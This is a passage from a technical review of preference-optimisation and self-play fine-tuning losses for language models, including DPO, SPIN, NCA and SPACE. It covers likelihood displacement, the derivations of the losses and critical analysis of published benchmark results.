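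To get past the ceiling, Chen and colleagues suggest a reference distribution that changes during training. The developers of verl, an open-source library for training language models by reinforcement learning, took up the idea in verl's *Recipe* (2025) for SPIN. Their version has the model write several answers to a school mathematics problem, ranks them by a fixed rule, and trains with the DPO loss on a better and a worse answer. The preferred answers improve as the model does. However, both answers in each pair now come from the model, without the reference answers that made SPIN easy to apply to any dataset, so the method needs a task on which a rule can tell a good answer from a bad one.

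## Noise Contrastive Alignment: scoring each answer by itself

SPIN uses the DPO loss, which can cause likelihood displacement in its reference answers. Suppose β times the score starts at 0 for both the reference answer and the model's own sample. If these values fall to −2 and −6, the loss drops as much as if they had moved to +2 and −2. Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) uses the binary form of NCE, which scores each answer by itself. Chen and colleagues, a different team from SPIN's, introduced NCA in 2024, partly to stop the chosen answer's probability from falling.

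### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

A loss on score differences allows likelihood displacement but doesn't cause it by itself. If a model stored a separate number for every answer, a small DPO step would always make the chosen answer more likely, because its log-probability would change in proportion to 1 − p(chosen) + p(rejected), which is never negative. But a real language model computes all its answers from the same parameters, so making one answer less likely also makes similar answers less likely.

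Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Unintentional Unalignment* and explained how this happens. Suppose a model represents each word with two numbers, the first of which measures agreement: (−2, 1) for No, (−3, 1) for Never and (2, 1) for Yes. Training it to prefer No to Never moves its internal state along the difference between their vectors, (1, 0), which points towards agreement. Each unit of movement lowers the raw score of No by 2 and that of Never by 3, so No gains on Never as intended, but it also raises the raw score of Yes by 2. If No starts with 85 per cent of the probability, Yes with 10 and Never with 5, No loses probability from the first step.

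Razin and colleagues saw the same thing in real models trained with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and forms of "Yes" were among the words that gained the most. When they trained it to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.27, but the words that gained included "Yes" with a space in front of it. They call the first kind of displacement catastrophic and the second benign.

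For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors that represent the text so far. CHES sums these vectors along each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. They ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher CHES scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Pal and colleagues, in their 2024 paper *Smaug*, had attributed this loss of probability to pairs with nearly the same wording, but edit distance did not predict it in this test.

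These findings suggest that displacement is more likely when a model's own samples are longer than the reference answers, since CHES tended to be high when the rejected answer was longer than the chosen one. The risk should also grow as the samples come to resemble the references, which happens when rounds of SPIN succeed.

Earlier SFT is another reason reference answers can become less likely. If SFT has already brought the frozen model to the references' distribution, the average score of a new reference answer is minus the KL divergence between the references and the trained model. That divergence is never negative, so any change to the model's distribution makes new reference answers less likely on average, whatever the loss. Only the answers in the training set can still gain probability on average, and in practice even those can become less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows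 both answers in the training pairs losing probability after training switched from SFT to DPO in a 410-million-parameter model.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found another weakness in the DPO loss. DPO's derivation penalises distance from the frozen model over all possible answers, but they proved that a penalty covering only the answers in the dataset leads to exactly the same loss. With this narrower penalty, the best solution cuts the probability of every answer in the dataset to at most 1/e, or 37 per cent, of its original value, as long as some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This condition is easy to meet because the dataset usually has only two answers per prompt. Minimising the DPO loss is therefore compatible with both answers scoring −1 or lower.

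### Whether the fall does harm

The clearest case of harm concerns safety. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. The model already refused most of these requests, so both answers were refusals for over 70 per cent of the prompts. DPO lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop, and keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. DPO on a separate set of answers, written by various other models and labelled by people, did not cause displacement or reduce refusals.

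However, the pairs that filtering discards may still contain useful information, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. In late SPIN rounds, where the two answers in each pair are most alike, a strict filter could remove most of the data.

Razin and colleagues themselves suggest that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probabilities of most tokens rose or fell by less than 2.5, but the worst-affected token in an answer typically lost about 10. If one token in a 300-token answer lost 10, the answer would become less likely even if every other token gained 0.03. The probability of a chosen answer can therefore fall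 while the model gets better at writing answers of that kind.

Im and colleagues attribute displacement to the DPO loss having no term that tracks total probability. Their version, N-DPO, penalises changes in the combined length-adjusted probability of the two answers in a pair. They compared it with two losses that raise the chosen answer's probability: DPO with an SFT term, and DPOP, from Pal and colleagues. In the table, "chat" is the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, and "tests" is the average change on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

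| Loss | Mistral-7B: chat | tests | Llama-3.1-8B: chat | tests | OLMo-7B: chat | tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.17 | – | 18.84 | – | 4.50 | – |
| DPO | 23.66 | −2.80 | 21.72 | −3.25 | 8.96 | −1.58 |
| N-DPO | 25.48 | −0.98 | 24.97 | +3.04 | 9.88 | +0.72 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.11 | +3.88 | 4.12 | +0.53 | 2.69 | −4.89 |
| DPOP | 18.22 | +0.81 | 15.92 | +1.38 | 4.42 | +1.28 |

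DPO made all three models better at chat and worse on the tests. DPOP improved the test results slightly but did not improve chat. Keeping the chosen answer's probability from falling seems to preserve a model's existing abilities but not make its answers more appealing. The SFT term's poor results on Llama are weaker evidence because that run seems to have failed. The trained model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one in only 38 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

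Failed runs may also explain some of the more dramatic results on the other side. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026), a correction meant to suppress the rejected answer while preserving the chosen one raised DPO's average on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 with Mistral-7B. Without the correction, DPO scored 22.7 per cent on ARC, about the same as guessing on four-option questions. Its score on school mathematics, about 38 per cent, hardly changed with the correction. The correction also did not help SimPO, another preference loss, which already averaged 36.4.

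Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, argue that lowering the probability of rejected answers can harm models that describe images. For some of their pairs, GPT-4o wrote the chosen description and the model in training wrote the rejected one, sometimes by continuing the opening of GPT-4o's text without seeing the image. The two descriptions share many correct words, so making the rejected one less likely also makes those words less likely. Huang and colleagues believe this makes the model rely on its language habits instead of the image. Their loss lowers the rejected answer's probability less strongly once the margin between the two answers is wide enough, and it generally beat DPO on tests of hallucination. That result is consistent with their explanation, but the loss changes more than the chosen answer's probability.

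Whether displacement is harmful thus depends on the task and on which answers gain the lost probability. A loss that prevents displacement is most useful on tasks where an answer that differs from the chosen one is likely to be wrong.

### From ratings to InfoNCA and NCA

Chen and colleagues developed NCA for datasets that give each prompt several answers with numerical ratings, such as the ratings from 0 to 10 that GPT-4 gave in UltraFeedback. Let R(y) be the rating of answer y. As in DPO, the aim is a model that earns high ratings while staying close to the frozen model, and the solution is

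target(y) = frozen(y) · e^(R(y)/α) / Z.

Here α is a temperature that sets how much the ratings count (unrelated to the α in α-SPIN), and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Chen and colleagues use NCE to learn this target, with the frozen model as the noise.

InfoNCA applies the ranking form. Imagine K answers, one from the target and the rest from the frozen model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that answer i is the one from the target is proportional to target(y_i)/frozen(y_i), which gives

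label_i = e^(R_i/α) / Σ e^(R_j/α).

Z has cancelled. The model's estimate of the same probability has r(y) = β · s(y) in place of R(y)/α, and InfoNCA trains this estimate to match the labels:

−Σ label_i · log [ e^(r_i) / Σ e^(r_j) ].

No one can draw answers from the target before training has produced it, so the theory assumes that all K answers come from the frozen model. The labels correct for this by giving more weight to answers that the target would produce more often. With two answers and α close to zero, the higher-rated answer gets a label of 1 and the other a label of 0. The loss then becomes the DPO loss, −log σ(r_w − r_l), where w marks the chosen answer and l the rejected one.

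NCA applies the binary form. Imagine a single answer that is equally likely to come from the target or the frozen model. The probability that it came from the target is σ(R/α − log Z), and Z no longer cancels because there is no second answer to compare. Chen and colleagues let the score r absorb it. The loss for K answers is then

−Σ [ label_i · log σ(r_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−r_i) ].

The first term raises each answer according to its label, and the second lowers all of them equally, since all of them count as samples from the frozen model. At the start, an answer therefore rises only if its label exceeds 1/K. With two answers and hard labels, this is the pairwise NCA loss:

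−log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l).

### A finite target for the chosen answer

The chosen answer appears twice in the pairwise loss, once as a sample from the target and once, with half the weight, as noise. The gradients of these two terms cancel when σ(−r_w) = ½σ(r_w), which gives r_w = log 2, or about 0.693. The loss raises the chosen answer's score when it is below that value and lowers it when it is above. The loss always pushes the rejected answer's score down, though less strongly as the score falls.

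At the first step, when all scores are zero, NCA raises r_w and lowers r_l with a weight of 0.25 each, half of DPO's 0.5. The two methods diverge once both scores start to fall. With r_w at −2 and r_l at −6, DPO's weight on both answers has shrunk to 0.018 because the margin is already wide. NCA raises the chosen answer's score with a weight of 0.82 and lowers the rejected answer's score with a weight of only 0.001.

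NCA therefore counteracts displacement but does not rule it out, and β determines how soon the correction takes effect. At β = 0.01, the default in Chen and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiments, a chosen answer whose log-probability has dropped by 5 has an r_w of only −0.05. This raises the upward weight only from 0.25 to 0.27. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a later loss for revised answers, also controls the chosen and rejected answers separately.

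Reference answers are already samples from the distribution that the model should learn, so the loss needs no substitute for the target. The ordinary binary form applies directly, without NCA's middle term. However, it stops raising a reference answer's likelihood only if the same answer also appears among the model's own samples. Answers hundreds of tokens long practically never repeat, so the ordinary form keeps raising the likelihood of every reference answer, though ever more weakly. NCA's middle term limits the increase for each pair separately, even if no answer repeats.

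The pairwise NCA loss does this by treating half of the noise as if it came from the references, which changes where training would ideally end. In the three-answer example, the references have probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the frozen model has (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). With β = 1, the ordinary binary form would end at the reference distribution, while the pairwise NCA loss is lowest at about (0.45, 0.35, 0.19), roughly halfway there. Answer B gains probability even though it is equally likely under the references and the frozen model. Stopping halfway could still be sensible with few reference answers, since it limits overfitting, but a model trained this way no longer estimates the references' distribution.

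### The normalisation problem

Because r absorbs Z, NCA's theory needs the average of e^r under the frozen model to equal 1. With r = s this always holds, because both models' probabilities sum to one. But Chen and colleagues use r = β · s with a β of 0.1 or 0.01. The average then becomes

Σ frozen(y)^(1−β) · trained(y)^β,

which is less than 1 for any β between 0 and 1 as soon as the model has moved. If the trained model in the three-answer example matches the references and β is 0.1, the average is 0.3 × 2^0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25^0.1, or about 0.970.

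Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible r reproduces the target exactly. But when β is below 1, no language model can have that r unless the target is the frozen model itself. This follows from their definitions, not from an experiment, and a shortfall of 3 per cent may matter little in practice. InfoNCA and DPO avoid the problem because any constant added to all the scores cancels out.

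A small β also means that the chosen answer's probability must rise by a very large factor to reach the finite target. At β = 0.1, r_w reaches log 2 (about 0.69) when the answer has become 1,024 times as likely as it was under the frozen model. At β = 0.01, the factor is about 10^30. A long answer may start with a probability low enough to allow such a rise. But if the frozen model already gives a short answer one time in a hundred, that answer can become at most a hundred times as likely, so at β = 0.1 its r_w can never exceed 0.46. Because r_w stays below the target, the loss keeps raising the answer's probability, much as SFT would.

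Chen and colleagues also tried removing the frozen model from the score, so that r was just β times the answer's log-probability. NCA's MT-Bench score fell from 7.52 to 5.82, below the 6.45 of the SFT model it started from. Adding an SFT term raised it only to 6.88. Scoring each answer by itself evidently works only if the score measures the answer's probability relative to its probability under the frozen model.

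### Results on reasoning tasks

The main evidence for NCA comes from UltraInteract, a set of answer pairs for mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8×7B, which combines eight expert networks, for one pass over these pairs with β = 0.1. Mistral-7B's training also included pairs from UltraFeedback.

| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: NCA | 8×7B: SFT | 8×7B: DPO | 8×7B: NCA |
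|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 60.9 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
| LeetCode (code) | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| GSM-Plus (mathematics) | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| TheoremQA (mathematics) | 7.0 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 25.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
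| SVAMP (mathematics) | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv (mathematics) | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| Average | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

NCA beat DPO by ten points on the smaller model and by nearly eight on the larger. Most of the gap on the larger model comes from DPO falling 6.2 points below SFT, while NCA improved on SFT by 1.6 points.

The two models also differed in their earlier training. Before the comparison, Chen and colleagues had trained the larger model by SFT on UltraInteract's preferred answers. For the smaller one they used an existing SFT model that had not had this stage. Its 11-point gain may therefore include much that it could have learned by imitating the same answers. About 86 per cent of that gain came from SVAMP and ASDiv, two sets of simple word problems on which the larger SFT model already scored above 85. On code,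 the smaller model's LeetCode score stayed the same and its HumanEval score fell slightly. The larger model gives the better estimate of how much a contrast adds after SFT on the preferred answers, and its gain was small.

During training, the probability of the preferred answers rose with NCA and fell with DPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference between the two methods on reasoning tasks, where the preferred answer is often the correct one. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing NCA with DPO plus an SFT term on the same data. The SFT term would also have kept the probability of the preferred answers from falling.

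### General instructions, and when to use NCA

On UltraFeedback, NCA had no clear lead. When Chen and colleagues used all four rated answers per prompt, NCA scored 7.52 on MT-Bench against 7.34 for DPO, but 90.3 against 90.6 on the original AlpacaEval. Human raters preferred NCA to DPO, with a win rate of 59.4 per cent. InfoNCA beat NCA on both automatic benchmarks, scoring 7.63 on MT-Bench and 92.4 on AlpacaEval. In a separate comparison with two answers per prompt, NCA was slightly behind InfoNCA, with 7.32 against 7.38 on MT-Bench and 89.9 against 90.7 on AlpacaEval.

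Both methods did better with four answers than with two, and the exact ratings probably had little to do with it. The default α was 0.01. If the ratings enter the formula on their original scale, a one-point advantage makes an answer's label e^100 times as large, so the best answer gets practically the whole label and the others serve only as rejected answers. When training on reference answers, it is therefore worth trying several samples from the model per prompt instead of one, as SPACE does. However, the UltraFeedback answers came from various models, while the theory assumes they come from the frozen model.

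Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where good answers are rare and the model should stay close to the preferred one. They consider DPO better suited to summaries or role-play, where the data show only that people liked one answer more than another. They also found NCA less sensitive than DPO to the settings α and β. In a search over many values of both, DPO sometimes collapsed when the model moved far from its starting point, but NCA did not.

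By this rule, whether NCA suits a set of reference answers depends on the kind of answer. A checked solution to a mathematics problem is a good answer to stay close to. Researchers have also tested NCA with experts' spoken replies as references, but each of those may be only one of many good ways to respond.

Staying close to the reference also means copying its mistakes. One of the paper's sample prompts asks how often the word "a" occurs in the sentence "a green double decker bus sitting on top of a parking lot". The correct count is two. The dataset's preferred answer, rated 9 out of 10, gave three, and so did the NCA model. The DPO model strayed further from the reference and answered eleven.

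Later work on text provides little evidence of how NCA compares with its rivals. Im and colleagues cite NCA but leave it out of their experiments. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about small differences between losses. It reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, five times each with different random seeds. After correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than ordinary DPO, including the best variant, which led by 4.1 points. By that standard, NCA's gain of 1.6 points over SFT on the larger model, reported without an error estimate, could easily be chance. Its lead of nearly eight points over DPO is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a setting in which DPO had made the model worse.

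## SPACE: self-play with a noise-contrastive loss

SPACE (Self-PlAy via Noise Contrastive Estimation) keeps SPIN's reference answers, samples from the model itself and repeated rounds, but replaces its loss with the binary form of NCE. Wang and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. In their experiments, SPIN's benchmark results peaked after a few rounds and then fell. They attribute the decline to SPIN's loss, which depends only on the gap between the scores of the reference answer and the model's own answer. They argue that as the model's answers come to resemble the references, this gap closes and the loss provides no training signal.

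### How a round works

A round of SPACE runs like a round of SPIN, except that the frozen model generates k own samples for each reference answer (k = 1 in the main experiments) and the trained model learns to judge each answer alone. The starting model need not have gone through SFT. For a reference answer y and its own samples y′, the binary loss is

−log σ(s(y) − log k) − Σ log σ(log k − s(y′)).

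The first term raises the reference answer's score, with weight σ(log k − s(y)). The second lowers the score of each of the model's own samples, with weight σ(s(y′) − log k). Neither weight depends on the other answer. The constant log k accounts for the mixture of references and samples. With k = 3, three in four answers are the model's own, so the classifier assigns a probability of 1/4 that an answer with a score of zero is a reference.

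SPACE has no β, which amounts to setting it to 1. Its algorithm also uses only the model's newest samples, whereas the original SPIN experiment mixed in samples from the previous round.

Like SPIN, SPACE can be derived as a game. The opponent tries to write answers that the newly trained model scores highly. Its average score is minus the KL divergence between the opponent and the trained model, so its best strategy is to match that model. SPIN's derivation needs an added distance penalty to reach the same conclusion.

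### What the theorems guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove three results. The first concerns the average push on the log-probability of an answer u, which is

k · frozen(u) / (trained(u) + k · frozen(u)) × (reference(u) − trained(u)).

The fraction is always positive, so training raises the probability of an answer that the model gives less often than it appears among the references, and lowers the probability of one that the model gives more often. The push is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The paper's main text has the frozen model's probability in the last bracket, but the proof in the appendix correctly has the trained model's. With the frozen model's probability, the push on an answer could never change direction during a round.

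The second theorem states that the loss is lowest when the model matches the reference distribution. This holds because the loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the ideal classifier's class probabilities and those given by the model, and this divergence is zero only if the two agree. The theorem is Gutmann and Hyvärinen's result applied to one round and, like theirs, it requires unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

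According to the third theorem, a model that has reached the reference distribution stays there in the next round. This follows directly from the second theorem, because the optimum doesn't depend on which distribution supplies the noise. The published proof instead wrongly assumes that if the model and the references have the same distribution, the model's sample and the reference answer in a pair are identical. Two samples from the same distribution can differ, as two rolls of a fair die usually do.

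SPIN also has this stability, although Wang and colleagues present it as a theoretical advantage of SPACE over SPIN. Chen and colleagues proved that a model matching the references already minimizes SPIN's loss for every β.

### Does SPIN's loss degenerate?

The case against SPIN depends on the same confusion between equal answers and equal distributions. If the two answers in a pair are identical, their scores are equal whatever the model's parameters, so SPIN's loss on that pair is always log 2, or 0.693. SPACE's loss on an identical pair depends on the parameters, but it is lowest at a score of zero, so it holds the answer at its old probability and adds no information about the references.

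When only the distributions match, most pairs still contain two different answers. Suppose that in the three-answer example the model has matched the reference distribution, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and a training step moves it to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A's score is now 0.154, B's is −0.405, and C's is still zero. In 46 per cent of pairs the two answers are identical, and the loss on these pairs stays at 0.693. But pairs of A and B occur equally often in both orders, and their average loss rises to 0.732. Over all pairs, SPIN's expected loss with β = 1 rises from 0.693 to about 0.709, so training would push the model back.

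SPACE's expected loss rises by 0.0158, nearly the same as SPIN's 0.0155. The increases are similar because, for small movements away from the references, both losses grow by about a quarter of the variance of the scores. At β = 1, the two methods therefore penalize such movements about equally.

The mistake may come from a misprinted formula. The SPACE paper gives SPIN's loss as the difference of two losses, ℓ(β · s(y)) − ℓ(β · s(y′)), where ℓ is the logistic loss. Chen and colleagues define it as the loss of a difference, ℓ(β[s(y) − s(y′)]). With the misprinted version, the two averages would cancel for every possible model once the distributions matched, and the objective would be constant. The degeneration argument is therefore sound for the misprinted loss, but SPIN doesn't use that loss.

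The worry still applies in a weaker form when β is small. The pull back towards the references grows with the square of β, so at β = 0.1 the same step raises SPIN's expected loss by only about 0.00016. The noise in the gradient, which comes from the particular answers drawn, shrinks only in proportion to β. The pull is therefore ten times weaker relative to the noise at β = 0.1 than at β = 1, and a model could drift for a long time. Raising β would correct this without changing the form of the loss.

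### SPIN as the ranking form of NCE

Wang and colleagues describe their work as the first to bring the idea behind NCE into self-play fine-tuning. SPIN's logistic loss was already a form of NCE, though the SPIN paper derives it from a game. It is the DPO loss, which at β = 1 is the ranking form of NCE with one noise sample, so it has the same ideal end point as SPACE.

SPIN and SPACE therefore differ in two ways that matter for training. SPACE scores each answer separately, and it fixes β at 1, whereas Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for their first three rounds of SPIN. A run of SPIN with β = 1 would have separated the effects of these differences, but the SPACE paper doesn't report one.

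### From the first step to the end of a round

When a round begins, every score is zero, and SPACE gives each reference answer the weight k/(k + 1) and each own sample 1/(k + 1). Because the own samples' contributions cancel on average at this point, only the reference term remains:

expected step = k/(k + 1) × the SFT step.

The factor is 1/2 for k = 1, 3/4 for k = 3 and 7/8 for k = 7, so SPACE, like SPIN, starts every round moving in the same average direction as SFT.

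The equality would last throughout training if SPACE copied the model after every step, as in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*. SPACE makes a new copy only once per round, which is roughly every 1,560 steps with 50,000 reference answers, two passes and batches of 64. At the other extreme, standard NCE never updates its source of noise, as *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes. Shorter rounds bring SPACE closer to SFT, and longer ones make it more like a classifier trained against fixed noise.

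SPIN and SPACE train differently once the model has moved away from its frozen copy. Suppose the score of a reference answer has risen to 1 and the score of the model's own sample has dropped to −9. With β = 1, SPIN has practically stopped training on the pair, because the margin of 10 leaves a weight of 0.00005. SPACE has practically stopped training on the sample, but it still raises the reference answer with a weight of 0.27. If the reference answer's score had instead fallen to −3, its weight in SPACE would be 0.95, so SPACE counteracts likelihood displacement. SFT counteracts it more strongly, because its weight on a reference answer never falls.

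### When answers never repeat

The theorems rely on the same answer appearing among both the reference answers and the model's own samples, which hardly ever happens with answers of several hundred words. The training data therefore push each answer's probability in only one direction, and the model can easily learn to classify them perfectly. If every token of a 300-token reference answer gains 0.02 in log-probability, the answer's score is 6, and the classifier gives it a 99.8 per cent chance of being a reference. Equally small decreases in log-probability on the model's own samples complete the separation. The lowest loss on the actual training set is close to zero, and a model can approach it without coming near the distribution that the theorem guarantees. SPACE has no equivalent of NCA's finite target to prevent this.

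SPACE is restrained in practice because answers share words and the model uses the same parameters for all of them. If a phrase is equally common in the reference answers and the model's own, the opposing updates to its probability roughly cancel, while a phrase more typical of the references becomes more likely. The balance holds, if at all, for recurring features of answers rather than whole answers. This is also a weakness, because once a few conspicuous features, such as length or a stock opening, are enough to separate the two sets, the weights shrink and subtler differences get little further training.

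Shrinking weights can also usefully limit how far training moves the model, and the limit depends on β. SPACE's weights fall below 0.01 at scores of about 5 on either side, whereas SPIN's at β = 0.1 fall that low only at a margin of about 50. A SPACE round may therefore move the model less than a SPIN round at the usual β, which could explain much of SPACE's steadiness.

Wang and colleagues tracked the scores during training. In the first round, SPIN lowered the scores of both the reference answers and the model's own samples, and the margin between them grew only because the samples' scores fell faster. SPACE raised the reference answers' scores and lowered the samples' scores, as intended. In SPACE's second and third rounds, the reference answers' scores hovered around zero while the samples' scores kept falling. Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that the model had found the optimum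 and was exploring the area around it.

The falling scores of the model's own samples are not very informative, because their expected score is minus the KL divergence between the frozen and the trained model, which turns negative however the model changes. The flat scores of the reference answers are more informative. Between the first round and the third, the average benchmark result rose by 1.65 points although the reference answers gained hardly any probability, so better imitation of them can't easily explain the gain. This is the most direct sign in the paper that the contrast did something other than imitation, though it rests on curves from a single run.

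### Results

Wang and colleagues trained two models, the base version of Mistral-7B and the Zephyr SFT model from the original SPIN experiment. They used 50,000 prompts and answers from UltraChat200k. The paper calls these reference answers human-annotated, but ChatGPT had again written them. They tested the models on the six benchmarks from the SPIN paper and four newer ones, including IFEval, which checks whether answers follow simple verifiable instructions.

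Besides SPIN, the SPACE paper adapts two other preference losses to the model's own samples. S-IPO targets a fixed margin between the two scores. S-SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token and uses no frozen model. The table gives the average over the ten benchmarks.

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
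| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral-7B, S-IPO | 48.42 | 48.54 | 48.13 | 48.24 | 48.45 | 48.42 |
| Mistral-7B, S-SimPO | 48.42 | 49.11 | 49.33 | 48.83 | 48.52 | 49.36 |
| Zephyr SFT, SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |
| Zephyr SFT, SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |

SPACE raised Mistral-7B's score by four points, and the score was still improving in the last round. IFEval rose from 23.63 to 35.90, TruthfulQA from 42.62 to 51.86, and GSM8K from 37.68 to 46.02. These three account for about three quarters of the total gain. Scores on tests of general knowledge, such as MMLU, barely changed.

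SPIN ended almost where it had started. Its GSM8K score went from 38.29 to 32.85, 40.26, 34.87 and 34.70 over the five rounds. These swings could mean that SPIN overshoots, as the ideal update does at small β, but they could also be chance. The paper reports one result per method and round, with no repeated runs or error bars. S-IPO's averages vary by 0.4 points with no trend, which gives a rough idea of the noise. SPACE's lead on Mistral-7B is far larger than that, but SPIN's decline of 0.76 points from its peak is less certain to be real.

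The last S-SimPO figure is doubtful because it depends on a single-round jump from 30.01 to 39.40 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while every other Mistral-7B run stayed close to 30. Without the jump, the average would be about 48.4. S-SimPO also has a theoretical weakness because it ignores the frozen model. When the model's distribution already matches that of the references and all answers are equally long, the expected loss is lowest if all answers are equally likely, so training would move the model away from the references.

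### How well the reruns represent SPIN

On the Zephyr model, SPACE led SPIN by only 0.21 points after three rounds, and most of its final lead of 1.74 came from SPIN's decline afterwards. No such decline occurred in the original SPIN experiment. The six benchmarks common to both papers allow a rough comparison, with these averages:

| Run on the Zephyr SFT model | Start | Best round | Last round |
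|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, original experiment (4 rounds) | 58.14 | 63.16 | 63.16 |
| SPIN, rerun in the SPACE paper (5 rounds) | 57.39 | 61.18 | 60.21 |
| SPACE (5 rounds) | 57.39 | 61.71 | 61.71 |

The original SPIN run gained 5.0 points, more than SPACE's 4.3, which suggests that the SPACE paper's rerun didn't show SPIN at its best. This doesn't make SPIN the better method, because the starting models and evaluation software may differ between the papers. In the original run, Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate starting in the third round, raised β to 5 in the fourth and mixed samples from two rounds. The SPACE paper's experimental settings list the optimiser, batch size and number of passes, but no β for SPIN and no mixing. Alami and colleagues had found that later rounds of SPIN added almost nothing without mixing.

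The starting scores are also odd. The Zephyr model is Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat200k, yet it starts 3.5 points below the base model. On IFEval it scores 2.76 and the base model scores 23.63, although SFT on conversations should make a model better at following instructions. The most likely explanation is that the tests' prompt format did not suit the Zephyr model. If so, part of any later gain on IFEval may come from a better fit with that format.

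The paper's sample answers also show how much an untuned base model has to learn. When asked to summarise a poet's career, Mistral-7B copied the passage word for word, but after one round of SPACE it wrote a proper summary. When asked which song a singer had dedicated to his grandfather, it listed four titles, but after three rounds it gave the reference answer word for word. By then it had made six passes over the references, so it may have memorised the answer if this prompt was in the training set.

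### More own samples, more rounds or more references

Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on eight H100 processors with one, three or seven of the model's own samples per reference answer. The results give limited support to Gutmann and Hyvärinen's advice to use as much noise as computation allows.

| k | Hours per round (sampling + training) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
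| 1 | 0.83 + 3.20 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 |
| 3 | 4.50 + 6.80 | 51.25 | 51.80 | 51.83 |
| 7 | 6.20 + 12.23 | 51.06 | 51.67 | 51.75 |

Using more of the model's own samples (a larger k) helped in the first round, but the advantage had gone by the third. Two rounds with k = 1 took about eight hours and did slightly better than one round with k = 3, which took more than eleven. A larger k also brought a trade-off that the averages don't show. After two rounds, the model trained with k = 7 scored higher than the one trained with k = 1 on IFEval (40.64 against 31.51) but lower on GSM8K (41.32 against 45.41).

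As with SPIN, training longer on the first round's samples did not replace a second round, because performance levelled off below the second round's result.

To compare SPACE with imitation, Wang and colleagues ran SFT on 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 examples. The largest set was the full 200,000-example dataset with each example duplicated, which amounts to extra passes over the same answers. SFT improved on the base model and then levelled off. Two rounds of SPACE on 50,000 references scored higher than SFT on the full 200,000.

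This comparison is better evidence that the contrast helps than the SFT control in the SPIN paper, because it starts from a base model and gives SFT four times as many references. However, SPACE did not use less computation. Its two rounds of two passes over 50,000 reference answers show the model 200,000 answers, counting repeats, plus as many of its own samples. The comparison still lacks an SFT run of four passes over the same 50,000 answers with SPACE's learning rate, and a test of whether SFT's own settings were the best available.

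### Discriminative Fine-Tuning

A related method sets each reference answer against several own samples at once. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, motivate it with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. A right and a wrong answer can differ only in their last token, and SFT on the right one may leave the wrong one fairly likely. Their method, DFT, maximises the share of the reference answer in a sum over all possible texts:

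−log p(y|x) + τ · log Σ p(y′|x)^(1/τ),

where τ is a temperature. The first term is the SFT loss, and the second penalises other likely answers.

At τ = 1, the second term vanishes because a language model's probabilities sum to one, so DFT is identical to SFT. At other values, the ideal result is the reference distribution raised to the power τ and rescaled, which is flatter than the reference distribution if τ is below 1. In theory, therefore, DFT is no better than SFT at matching the reference distribution.

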